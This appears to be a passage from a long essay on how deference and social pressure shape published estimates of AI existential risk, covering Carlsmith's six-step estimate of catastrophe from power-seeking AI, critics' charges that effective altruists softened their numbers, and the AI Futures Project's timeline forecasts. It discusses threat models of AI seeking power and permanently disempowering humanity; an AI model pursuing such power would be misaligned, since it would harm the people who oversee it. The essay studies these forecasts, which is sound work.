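Social influence is most likely to help when accurate people stick to their estimates and the others move towards them. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves a version of this mathematically, in which influence improves a group's estimate if the more accurate members have more of it and worsens the estimate if they have less. This fits what happened in Becker's equal networks. On Estimize, by contrast, the users with the most-viewed forecasts were no more accurate than the rest, but later forecasters still followed them.

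Becker's participants also all guessed before seeing anyone else's guess, so every impression entered the discussion. Estimize users normally forecast one after another, so early forecasts could influence later ones. Da and Huang found that early errors were more likely to persist when more of the later users had looked at the existing forecasts.

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, built a mathematical model of people who drift towards one another's opinions. They concluded that whether influence helps or harms a group also depends on how varied and how accurate its members' guesses are to begin with. Most of the Zurich students, for example, guessed too low, but a few guessed so high that the average first guess for the number of murders was 838, when the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues think the groups' error fell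 slightly because seeing an inflated average pulled the low guesses up towards the truth.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on data from four earlier experiments with 2,885 people in total. Groups did better with unequal influence among members when a few guesses were enormous, because a simple average gave those guesses too much weight, and better with equal influence when the guesses were spread more evenly.

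Nobody can check which of these conditions holds for AI risk. The short-term results of the 2022 forecasting tournament favoured neither high nor low estimates, so there is no known group of accurate people for the others to follow. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Gabriel Madirolas and Gonzalo de Polavieja propose using people's resistance to influence as a clue to their accuracy, since those who changed their guesses least in the Zurich experiment tended to be closer to the truth. But this won't settle an argument between LeCun and Yudkowsky, who hold opposite extreme views and have both resisted a great deal of influence.

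Lewis complained that his own community of effective altruists and rationalists praised independent thinking but in practice deferred heavily to a few "thought leaders", which makes the unequal networks especially relevant. If they do this on AI risk, the community's average may be little better than the judgement of those few people, however many others repeat it. Publishing impressions would help outsiders see whether this is happening.

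### Climate scientists and "least drama"

The students and the Estimize users had no reason to prefer a high or a low answer, but scientists who warn of a disaster may face more pressure in one direction than the other. In *Climate change prediction*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) concluded that climate scientists had more often understated the dangers of global warming than exaggerated them, although critics often accused them of exaggeration. They found that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had underestimated several important changes. Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

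The IPCC's treatment of ice sheets is an example. Its 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out the possibility that ice would start flowing into the sea much faster, because the IPCC thought that scientists did not understand the process well enough to estimate it. The report stated this omission, but someone who saw only the range would not have known that it excluded the outcome that worried some ice specialists most.

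Brysse and colleagues mainly blame the values that scientists learn in their training, such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. A scientist who makes a dramatic claim seems to violate these values even if the evidence supports the claim. This isn't deference as Lewis means it, and some of it may be closer to strategic softening. But it gives a reason to doubt that people's adjustments will cancel out. If a high estimate of AI risk is more embarrassing than a low one, people like Ana will adjust more than people like Ben and Carla, and the public average will be too low.

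The pressure can also push estimates up, and Brysse and colleagues mention some cases, though fewer, in which the assessments predicted too much change. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 1% may find it awkward to say so at a meeting of people who have devoted their careers to reducing it. Sceptics there have more reason to adjust their numbers, so the group's average will be too high.

### Who can use the impressions

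Lewis's argument works best when people's impressions contain separate information, but AI researchers read the same papers and often work in the same few organisations. Suppose 100 of them publish impressions whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. The average is then only about as accurate as the average of two impressions with unrelated errors, since 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) is roughly 2. Hiding the researchers' numbers from one another until everyone has answered would not help much, because most of the influence happened years earlier. When Lewis considers whether God exists, he similarly gives little weight to the fact that most people are believers, because they did not reach that belief independently.

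Impressions are also harder to combine than adjusted estimates. The Zurich students' first guesses were so lopsided that their ordinary average was usually further from the truth than a single student's guess. Lorenz and colleagues got a good collective answer only by averaging the logarithms of the guesses. A journalist who collects impressions of AI risk must likewise choose how to average them, and must notice when two people are estimating different events. Experts who have spent months discussing each other's reasons may combine the impressions better than the journalist.

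The argument also depends on the listener hearing from many people. On Estimize, a reader who could see only one forecast would have done slightly better with one from a user who had seen other users' forecasts. Someone who hears a single AI researcher on the radio is in much the same position. Impressions are more useful to people who run surveys or write assessments, because they can ask everyone the same question. They could copy the Estimize pilot by asking each researcher for an impression first, then showing the group's answers and asking for a revised estimate. They could then see who had changed their number and by how much.

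## Open Philanthropy and the charge that modesty was used as cover (2021 to 2026)

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was about 5%. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the research on AI risk, so researchers who wanted its money had reason to care what its staff believed. Critics have cited the 5% ever since as an example of effective altruists understating the danger, and some say effective altruists used modesty as an excuse to do so.

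### Six claims and a product of 5%

Carlsmith broke the danger down into six claims about the years up to 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% |
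| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six claims, so his estimate was closer to 6% or 7%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't specify which of the six probabilities he had changed, but raising both of the 40% figures to 60% would be enough, giving 11.6%.

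Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the number much too low, putting his own estimate above 77%. He used three steps instead of Carlsmith's six, giving 85% to the technology arriving, 95% to alignment being hard and 95% to catastrophe if both were true. To get 77% from six equally likely steps, each would need to be about 96% likely, whereas Carlsmith's six average about 61%. Much of the gap came from their views of how people would respond. Soares expected civilisation to handle the problem so badly that it could fail even if alignment was not very hard.

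Yudkowsky attributes Carlsmith's 5% estimate to what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People rarely give any single step a probability close to 100%, so the more steps they list, the lower the product. Six steps at 80% each give only 26%. Carlsmith knew about this objection and included a version with three claims, which gives 4.6%. But he had tried to keep the two versions consistent and said he was used to thinking in six steps, so the similar result is only weak evidence against the objection.

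Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, worked through the same six claims without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, and later thought 4% was more accurate. Someone could therefore reach a figure as low as Carlsmith's without copying it, but because Shah used the same steps, any flaw in them would have affected his estimate too. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland suspected that the steps were flawed. Carlsmith had asked what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and Lifland thought it might be more natural to ask what must go right for the world to become safe. If he was right, the 5% was Carlsmith's honest impression, but it was too low because of how the argument was structured.

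### How much deference the 5% contained

Carlsmith did not say whether the 5% was an impression or an adjusted estimate. He called the numbers his "current best guesses", which sounds like an adjusted estimate, but he explained nearly all of them with his own arguments about AI. The exception was the 65% on the first claim, which he said drew on expert opinion and Open Philanthropy's earlier investigations as well as his own judgement.

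Carlsmith also tried to "hazily incorporate" two more general doubts into the probabilities, which he called "outside view" considerations. One was that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, which involves no deference. The other was that the people he talked to most about AI risk, including his friends and colleagues, were heavily selected for being worried about it. This second doubt does concern other people's opinions, but he was adjusting away from them to correct for their influence.

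The 5% is therefore closer to an impression than to an adjusted estimate like Liam Robins's 17%. We can't work out what estimate Carlsmith would have given without his two doubts, because he built them into the six probabilities instead of adjusting the final figure for them.

Both doubts lower the estimate. A critic might ask why Carlsmith didn't also consider that his worried friends could have understood something he had missed. He gave a partial answer to readers of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the forum post announcing the report. He felt that he had by then "heard the main arguments", and if he had, he could learn little new from his friends' alarm. He also thought AI safety researchers were in a much weaker position than the climate scientists of the IPCC. He would have raised his estimate in deference to a large, established body of experts with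 precise models, but not to a small field whose members had mostly joined because they were worried.

### The complaint about low-balling

Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, was the most persistent critic in that discussion. He worried that effective altruists had a record of "low-balling" the risk in public. One of his examples was a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, which gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky had stated only the lower end of his range, and readers would remember that number. Another example was the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%. Bensinger believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have said more than 10%.

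Bensinger thought this happened when someone with a fairly accurate impression, say 25% or 70%, worried that saying it aloud would make them look like a crackpot. They would then find a way to justify something between 1% and 10%, which let them say that disaster was unlikely but still worth preventing. He did not know whether Carlsmith had done this, and apologised for speculating about people's motives.

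Bensinger's imagined forecaster may believe the number she gives. If she talks herself into 5% and would bet on it, the fear of embarrassment has distorted her belief rather than softened her statement of it. An outsider would have trouble telling the two apart, and she might too.

Carlsmith replied that people can also overstate a risk to be on the safe side, and that he had tried to avoid both errors. Bensinger had argued that 5% is no more cautious a forecast than 95%. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, replied that most events as specific as "AI permanently disempowers humanity" never happen, so a low figure needs less justification than a high one. Gregory Lewis, who had defended modesty in 2017, added that good forecasters often break a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

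Shah doubted Bensinger's 80% claim and offered to bet against it, which led Bensinger to run a survey. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reported a median of 20% for a drastic loss of humanity's future value because people had done too little technical safety research, and 30% for such a loss because AI systems did not do what their operators intended. Another survey that year found a median of only 10% for any existential catastrophe due to AI, even though that event is broader. Safety researchers were clearly more worried than Carlsmith, but the surveys differed on how much more.

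Commenting on the results, Ryan Carey thought the gap between the two camps was to be expected given their biases. In his view, people who estimated about 3% gave low numbers to protect the credibility of their name, brand or field, while people who estimated about 30% had chosen to work on safety because they were already severely concerned.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky had attacked modest epistemology in general in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argued that whether to trust experts over one's own judgement depends on what the experts gain by being right. Amateurs who think a share price is wrong should usually assume they are mistaken, because professionals would already have made money by correcting the price. But nobody at a central bank gets rich by setting the correct monetary policy. Yudkowsky had believed for years that the Bank of Japan was creating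 too little money, and he felt vindicated when it changed course under a new governor and the economy improved.

Yudkowsky also gave a more personal example. His partner had severe winter depression, and the usual light boxes did not help. He had found no study of whether much more light would help people for whom light boxes had failed, but he filled their home with bright LED bulbs, and she got better. A modest person might have assumed that doctors would already have tried something so simple, and not bought the bulbs.

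Yudkowsky argued in the book that modesty often has more to do with social fear than with evidence. People resent anyone who seems to claim unearned status, for example by saying they know better than the experts. Some people hold back to avoid that resentment, and others because they are afraid of failing. Both may then describe their caution as humility. He recommended that people instead make many small bets and predictions, and find out from the results when their own judgement is reliable.

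Yudkowsky's argument gives some reason to doubt machine-learning researchers' estimates of extinction risk, since no one rewards them for getting those right. But no one rewards Yudkowsky for getting them right either. His remedy is for people to learn from experience whether their judgment is good, which they can do with central banks or light bulbs but not with human extinction, because it can only happen once. And in the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on other questions hardly predicted their estimates of extinction risk.

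In an earlier essay, which Bensinger quoted to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky applied the same criticism to a scientific danger. In the 1930s the physicist Enrico Fermi gave about a 10% chance that splitting uranium would release the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Yudkowsky argued that chain reactions followed naturally from known physics, and that Fermi had no good reason to lower the probability. The example shows that a great scientist can be too cautious, but Yudkowsky chose it knowing that chain reactions had proved possible. If Fermi gave 10% to ten such possibilities, we should expect about one of them to come true.

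If Yudkowsky is right, modest people are making a mistake, but they still sincerely believe the figures they report.

### Yudkowsky's account of the funder (December 2025)

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, made a more specific accusation and invited people to refute it. He said that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had held badly reasoned views about AI, which had controlled the funding and which they had publicly promoted at the expense of saner ones. His examples were Carlsmith's 5% and a 2020 report by Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose median date for transformative AI was 30 years away. He compared the situation to a sinking ship on which one person urges everybody into the lifeboats while someone in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week.

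Yudkowsky said he would not be impressed to hear that Open Philanthropy had tolerated internal dissent. He wanted evidence from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 that people who expected AI sooner, or put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding or had the funder's public backing.

The Oxford half of Yudkowsky's claim held up worst. The philosopher Toby Ord had run an exercise in 2017 with colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight of them gave median dates for AGI ranging from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034, only 17 years away. But Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI was 10%, so his reply contradicted Yudkowsky about when people had expected AI to arrive, not about how dangerous they had thought it.

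Another Oxford researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, thought Yudkowsky was right about the direction in which their beliefs differed from his own, but had overstated the size of the difference. He remembered the funder's reports as "earnest attempts" to work out what was true and let others criticise the reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were very earnest, but thought they had failed to notice how hard it is to keep one's beliefs from drifting towards what funders and friends like to hear. He was accusing them of self-serving error rather than of saying things they didn't believe.

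Under the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one of the commenters who had worked with Open Philanthropy agreed that if it had an institutional view in 2020, it was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. He denied that it had tried to promote those beliefs, and said it had published the reports to advance the discussion. When he worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, he had asked someone there for an opinion. The person declined because the funder didn't want grantees to adjust their views to match its own.

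Other replies concerned what the money was for. One commenter said staff made many grants specifically for the possibility that AI would arrive early and be dangerous, because they thought they could do the most good in that case. He had considered Carlsmith's report silly at the time, and believed most people making grants on AI risk had higher estimates than Carlsmith. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought grants from people who say the problem is distant and probably survivable tend to produce papers that make things worse.

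A commenter who oversaw the funder's AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, conceded that AI now looked closer than he had thought. He still defended the decisions, because he had thought even a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 justified urgent action. In August 2022 he had published a range for the risk of an AI takeover, and he said he would now put the top of such a range lower, perhaps around 50%.

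The most damaging recollection came from a commenter who recalled attending a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The hosts took the possibility of early AGI seriously but insisted that nobody repeat this. They feared that others would hear that AI was important, but not that it was dangerous, and rush to build it.

If the recollection is accurate, people close to the funder deliberately hid from the public when they thought AI would arrive. They did so to avoid starting a race, not out of modesty, and the belief they hid was not about how likely AI was to end in disaster. Another participant's account makes it unlikely that the funder itself was suppressing short timelines. He had helped with an Open Philanthropy report that forecast faster AI progress than Cotra's, and said that its basic model existed by December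 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT.

### Bensinger and Alexander (April 2026)

Bensinger made the accusation of insincerity openly in April 2026. Asked on X what effective altruists had done wrong about AI, he said that many of them spun their statements instead of reporting their impressions, and that they used modest epistemology "opportunistically" to dismiss unwelcome views and win public-relations battles. He named Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". He said they believed that worried people should play down their concerns for now, to avoid looking alarmist and to have influence later.

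Scott Alexander, whose own estimate is about 20%, replied that this was untrue. Apart from the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, he had not seen effective altruists lie or equivocate much. He pointed out that Karnofsky had publicly given a p(doom) of 50% and called the situation terrifying, and that Amodei had given a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly". He argued that they did not say the situation was hopeless because they did not think it was. He accepted that Open Philanthropy was careful about its wording, but thought MIRI would have done less harm if it had been equally careful. He believed MIRI's early excitement about superintelligence had helped bring Sam Altman and Elon Musk into the field.

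Alexander may have quoted the upper limit of Karnofsky's range as a best guess. Four months earlier, Karnofsky had apparently put that limit at about 50%, though he may have become more worried since. Amodei's 25% covers any very bad outcome. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote on LessWrong that Amodei genuinely thinks catastrophic misalignment is less than 5% likely. Alexander largely agreed, and added that Amodei seems much more worried about something like a permanent dictatorship.

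Shlegeris criticised both men in a long reply. He knew the people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy and thought they had been reasonably honest about it in public. They had never pressed him to play down his own concerns. He thought Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours talking to them about this and had no idea what they believed. He granted that some effective altruists equivocate or are shy about their beliefs, but thought the Open Philanthropy group was less prone to this than many others.

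Bensinger apologised for sounding as if he was criticising everyone at Open Philanthropy, and called his phrase about Amodei and the cluster "needlessly confusing and sloppy". He accepted that many staff had reasonable views, but still thought the broader culture encouraged people to sound reassuring. Alexander also withdrew his claim that MIRI had a deliberate strategy of undermining effective altruists.

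Bensinger stood by his criticism of Anthropic. He said few people outside the field would know what "really, really badly" meant, and that Amodei had given the number only because an interviewer asked for it on stage. Bensinger wanted to judge a company by the average of its statements, with the most prominent ones weighted most heavily. He also quoted Amodei telling lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" made them hard to approach through policy. Bensinger found this indefensible from someone who expected extremely powerful AI within a few years.

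### Evidence for the charge

The figures in these disputes look further apart than they are, because they refer to different events.

| Whose figure | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, above 10% a year later |
| Soares | The same | Above 77% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Catastrophe if AI matches top scientists while still as opaque as in 2020 and the world order is intact | Above 95% |
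| Bensinger's survey, 2021 | Drastic loss of future value, for either of two reasons, with no date | Medians of 20% and 30% |
| Amodei | "Things go really, really badly" | 25% |
| Amodei, according to Shlegeris | Catastrophic misalignment | Below 5% |

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about the same event. But the two figures for Amodei are consistent, and neither shows that he adjusts his estimate to suit his audience.

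To show that someone used modesty as cover, a critic would need evidence such as a higher estimate given in private than in public, or a pattern of deferring only to sceptics. A message asking colleagues to lower their estimates would be stronger evidence.

Nobody in these discussions produced such a message. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled Cotra saying some years ago that people should present their worries selectively, and was about 75% confident that this was in writing. He offered to look for it but said that would take a long time. Shlegeris asked ChatGPT to search Cotra's published work, and it found nothing that clearly matched. Habryka also believed that the funder had cut off groups because they would not communicate strategically. His own organisation was one of those that lost funding, so he was well placed to know but hardly neutral. Shlegeris thought Habryka's account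 was a poor summary of what the funder had done.

There is slightly more evidence that modesty was used only to lower estimates. Both of Carlsmith's outside-view doubts lowered his estimate. Yudkowsky also complained that all the prize money in the funder's contest for criticism of its views on AI went to people arguing for later AI and lower risk. But Carlsmith stated his doubts openly and gave a reason for each, and another commenter had the impression that the staff were not excited by the contest's entries. Carlsmith also more than doubled his estimate in May 2022, before ChatGPT made high figures more respectable, which one would not expect from someone guarding his reputation.

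In the clearest case of modesty lowering an estimate at Open Philanthropy, a member of the AI governance team disclosed the adjustment himself. He wrote that his inside view since 2010 had been that if anyone built superintelligence under roughly current conditions, probably everyone would die or be severely disempowered. His all-things-considered view, which included partial deference to many others, was more agnostic and had not consistently been above "probably". He was answering Yudkowsky's suspicion that effective altruists use milder wording because of what one can say in polite company. Like Hinton, he thought disaster more likely than not by his own reasoning and was less sure after adjusting for other people's views, but he labelled both views, so readers could judge the adjustment.

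Amodei's remark to lawmakers is better evidence of softening, though not of softening through modesty. He described the long-term danger as distant, which is hard to reconcile with his own forecasts, but he did not tell them that other experts were less worried than he was. His intent can't be determined from one sentence, and he may have meant that legislators would find it easier to start with smaller and more immediate risks. But a senator who heard only that sentence would not have guessed that Amodei put the chance of things going really badly at one in four.

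Social pressure can also raise estimates. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, reported in 2023 that he saw it pushing people towards higher numbers. He gave this as a reason for distrusting estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, and he also suspected that people put more effort into finding and spreading arguments for alarm than arguments against it. One reply to Yudkowsky made a related point, that rationalists defer heavily to him and underestimate how much they do. Sempere's report is one person's impression, as Bensinger's is, and neither measured how strong the pressure was.

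If most of the grantmakers had higher estimates than Carlsmith, as the commenter on Yudkowsky's post believed, the public got a misleading picture of Open Philanthropy even if nobody softened their own estimate. Carlsmith wrote that the report gave his own views and not the institution's, but his was the detailed public estimate that gave a number, so readers took 5% as the funder's position. Publishing an anonymous staff poll alongside the report would have corrected this and let Bensinger test his suspicion.

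## Publishing the adjustment: the AI Futures Project and Scott Alexander (2025 and 2026)

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, already publishes its members' differing estimates under their own names. It became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The group now publishes the output of a mathematical model together with what it calls its members' "all-things-considered" forecasts, and explains the differences.

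The forecasts are about when AI will reach certain abilities, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. When a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* asked how the group's p(doom) had changed, someone, apparently one of the authors, replied that they didn't track it closely. But a researcher could report p(doom) in the same way, and the group's posts show how much readers can learn about an adjustment when the forecaster writes it down.

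### Model output and forecast side by side

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. It extends the trend, allowing for limits on computing power and for AI speeding up AI research. The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the project, each choose their own inputs, so each gets a different output, which he then adjusts. The table gives the median dates.

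| Forecast | Milestone | Model output | All-things-considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at nearly everything | About mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | About December 2027 | November 2027 |

Lifland gave two main reasons for moving the forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. The model probably contained undiscovered mistakes, and it did not account properly for a possible shortage of training data. Neither reason relies on anyone else's forecast, so Lifland's 18-month adjustment turns the model's output into something close to an independent impression, although the group calls the result all-things-considered. The same is true of his January forecast for AI that matches top experts, which he set 18 months earlier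 than the model's output because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

Other people influenced Lifland in ways that are harder to measure. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes a history of his medians for AGI. In 2021 his median was 2060, and he discounted early dates because he thought people who worked on AI were selected for expecting AGI soon. His median was 2038 by January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. He had forgotten exactly why he made the last change, but thought it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner.

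Kokotajlo's case is the reverse, because he deferred explicitly but inside the model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simple version of the model based on "uplift", meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI's help. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and thought it would be about 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, so it must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought it was longer.

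If each doubling takes 5 months, the Automated Coder arrives after 21 months, in May 2028; if each takes 3.5 months, it arrives after 15, in November 2027. Deference therefore delays the date by about six months in the simple version. The full model is more complicated and gives an earlier date, so the effect there may be different. But Kokotajlo's final forecast was only one month earlier than his model's output, and he subtracted that month because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Someone who compared only those two dates would conclude that he had hardly deferred to anyone.

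This example also makes it harder to distinguish a verdict on the question itself from testimony about other matters. The doubling time is formally a separate matter, so Kokotajlo's model output could still count as his own impression, but in practice accepting Lifland's doubling time means accepting much of his date as well.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also deferred to outsiders, giving a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. In a footnote, the group argued that if nobody at the companies thought they could build an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it would happen, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour. The group noted that many other researchers expected later dates, and did not specify how much the company researchers' views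 had changed its own estimate.

### How readers understood the forecasts

Publishing several numbers did not prevent confusion. When the new model appeared, its website showed the output for Lifland's inputs by default, and the group explained this on the page. The Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers still attributed the dates to Kokotajlo. Some also compared the single year the group had once thought most likely with a new median, which made the group's change of mind look larger. The group wrote to the newspapers, but only one replied, and it denied any mistake in its article. The group then changed the website to show Kokotajlo's version first.

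A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found it odd that Lifland and Kokotajlo published separate forecasts, and asked whether they were failing to persuade each other. In August 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030 and Kokotajlo's was November 2027. A joint forecast of late 2028 would have hidden from newcomers that two people who built the same model and discussed it for years still disagree.

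By November they agreed much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed its development. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. Even the model run with Kokotajlo's inputs had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by then.

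Lifland had moved a previous forecast to a later date to allow for unknown errors, and was glad he had when an improved model also gave a later date. He made the same kind of adjustment in December 2025 and August 2026, but the November evidence suggests that those two adjustments were in the wrong direction. In each case, though, he was comparing his forecasts with newer forecasts, because the milestones themselves had not been reached.

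The authors' agreement also depends heavily on one METR report. Someone who had counted their forecasts as several opinions should now count them as fewer, because they would all be wrong if METR had misjudged the speed-up in AI research. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that people were changing their minds too quickly. He argued that METR's findings are about the automation of AI research and don't show that the resulting systems will soon surpass experts in other fields.

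### Sam Clarke's request

In October 2022 the researcher Sam Clarke asked people on the Effective Altruism Forum to say whom they were deferring to whenever they gave a date for advanced AI. Otherwise a newcomer who meets ten people expecting advanced AI around 2040 can't tell whether they all took the date from the same report.

Clarke also surveyed people about whom they deferred to. Each of the 91 respondents could name up to three people. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written Open Philanthropy's 2020 report on the subject. Both answers were at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The respondents were volunteers, so the results show who was influential among people keen enough to answer, and they do not show how much weight respondents gave each person they named.

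The people named had also relied on some of the same work. Karnofsky relied on Cotra's report for his forecasts. Kokotajlo remembers going through her spreadsheet, changing the inputs he thought were wrong and getting a median of about 2030. A respondent who deferred to all three would have counted the same method three times, with different numbers. Naming one's advisers therefore only partly remedies double counting, because the listener must also know whom the advisers relied on.

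### Scott Alexander's 20%

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, published *My AI Opinions* on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, after an argument with someone who had misinterpreted his views. In the post, he did most of what Clarke had asked for. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates, but prefers Lifland's later ones to Kokotajlo's. He agrees with Lifland's general outlook when they talk, and he can't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow progress. He also has what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons". The outside view here is presumably that a forecast closer to what other experts expect is more likely to be right, which is a reason to believe the later date. "Cowardly" suggests that the later date is also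 more comfortable to defend. Alexander was probably half joking, but his phrase is as ambiguous as Hinton's reason for not giving his higher figure.

Alexander does not defer at all on whether AI will turn against people. He is more optimistic than most people who think about AI safety, and suspects this is because he doesn't understand the technical methods well enough to see their flaws. Most alignment specialists are more worried than he is, while ordinary people, most other AI experts and common sense favor less worry. He gives the two sides about equal weight as evidence, so he concludes that other people's opinions give him no reason to change his estimate in either direction.

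Two sides with equal weight cancel out only if they are equally far from one's own view, and whether they are depends on the pooling rule. Suppose the specialists say 60% and everyone else says 2%. Averaging the probabilities gives 31%, which should raise Alexander's estimate from 20%, while averaging the log odds gives 15%, which should lower it. He may have had other numbers in mind, and he was describing a judgement rather than a calculation. Still, he says he has not adjusted his estimate on this question, so it is close to an independent impression.

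Alexander's usual p(doom) of 20% also excludes some existential risks. He defines a point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to do so. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way, for example under a dictator who controls the AI, or through a nuclear war along the way. That 30% of the remaining 80% adds 24 points, for a total of 44%. Quoting only the 20% therefore leaves out more than half of the existential risk under Nick Bostrom's broad definition, though Alexander published both parts in the same post.

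### The arithmetic behind 12%, 18% and 20%

Alexander first settled on 20% before he considered an international pause in AI development realistic. He now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger completely, only the other 60% of cases would carry any risk, and his estimate would fall to

0.6 × 20% = 12%.

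He gives two reasons for rejecting this result. A pause is more likely if AI develops slowly and causes frightening accidents first, and AI would be less dangerous in those cases anyway. A pause would also mostly postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries, and p(doom) as he understands it does not fall just because the disaster comes later.

Alexander thinks his true estimate is a few points above 20% if there is no pause, and a few points below it, perhaps 18%, once he allows for the possibility of one. If "a few points above" means 22%, we can work out what he must believe about the cases with a pause:

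0.6 × 22% + 0.4 × 12% = 18%.

So the risk would be about 12% with a pause and 22% without one. Some of that difference would come from pauses being more likely in safer circumstances, and the rest from the extra time for research. This seems consistent with his view that a really good alignment team with years to work would face 20 percentage points less risk than a mediocre team in a hurry.

Alexander nevertheless reports 20% in both cases. He jokes that "the haters and losers" get angry at overly specific numbers such as 18%. He concedes that he may not have fully absorbed the idea that a pause is possible, or may be too attached to a number with "socially useful properties", such as not sounding too high or too low. Two months earlier, he told Rob Bensinger that effective altruists rarely equivocated about AI risk.

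This admission is unusually frank, but it doesn't show strategic softening, since rounding 18% to 20% slightly raises the risk he reports. If his attachment to 20% also made him too quick to reject the 12%, it kept his public figure even further above what he ought to believe. Only his estimate without a pause would be softened, because he rounds it down by perhaps two points. The attachment could have mattered more when he first chose 20%. If he had been undecided between 15% and 35%, 20% may have seemed more accurate than it was because nobody would find it absurd. The post doesn't describe how he chose it.

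### Telling deference from softening

Alexander and Hinton have both publicly given estimates that could reflect other people's opinions, a wish to be taken seriously, or both. An outsider can't observe their motives but can check how each behaves.

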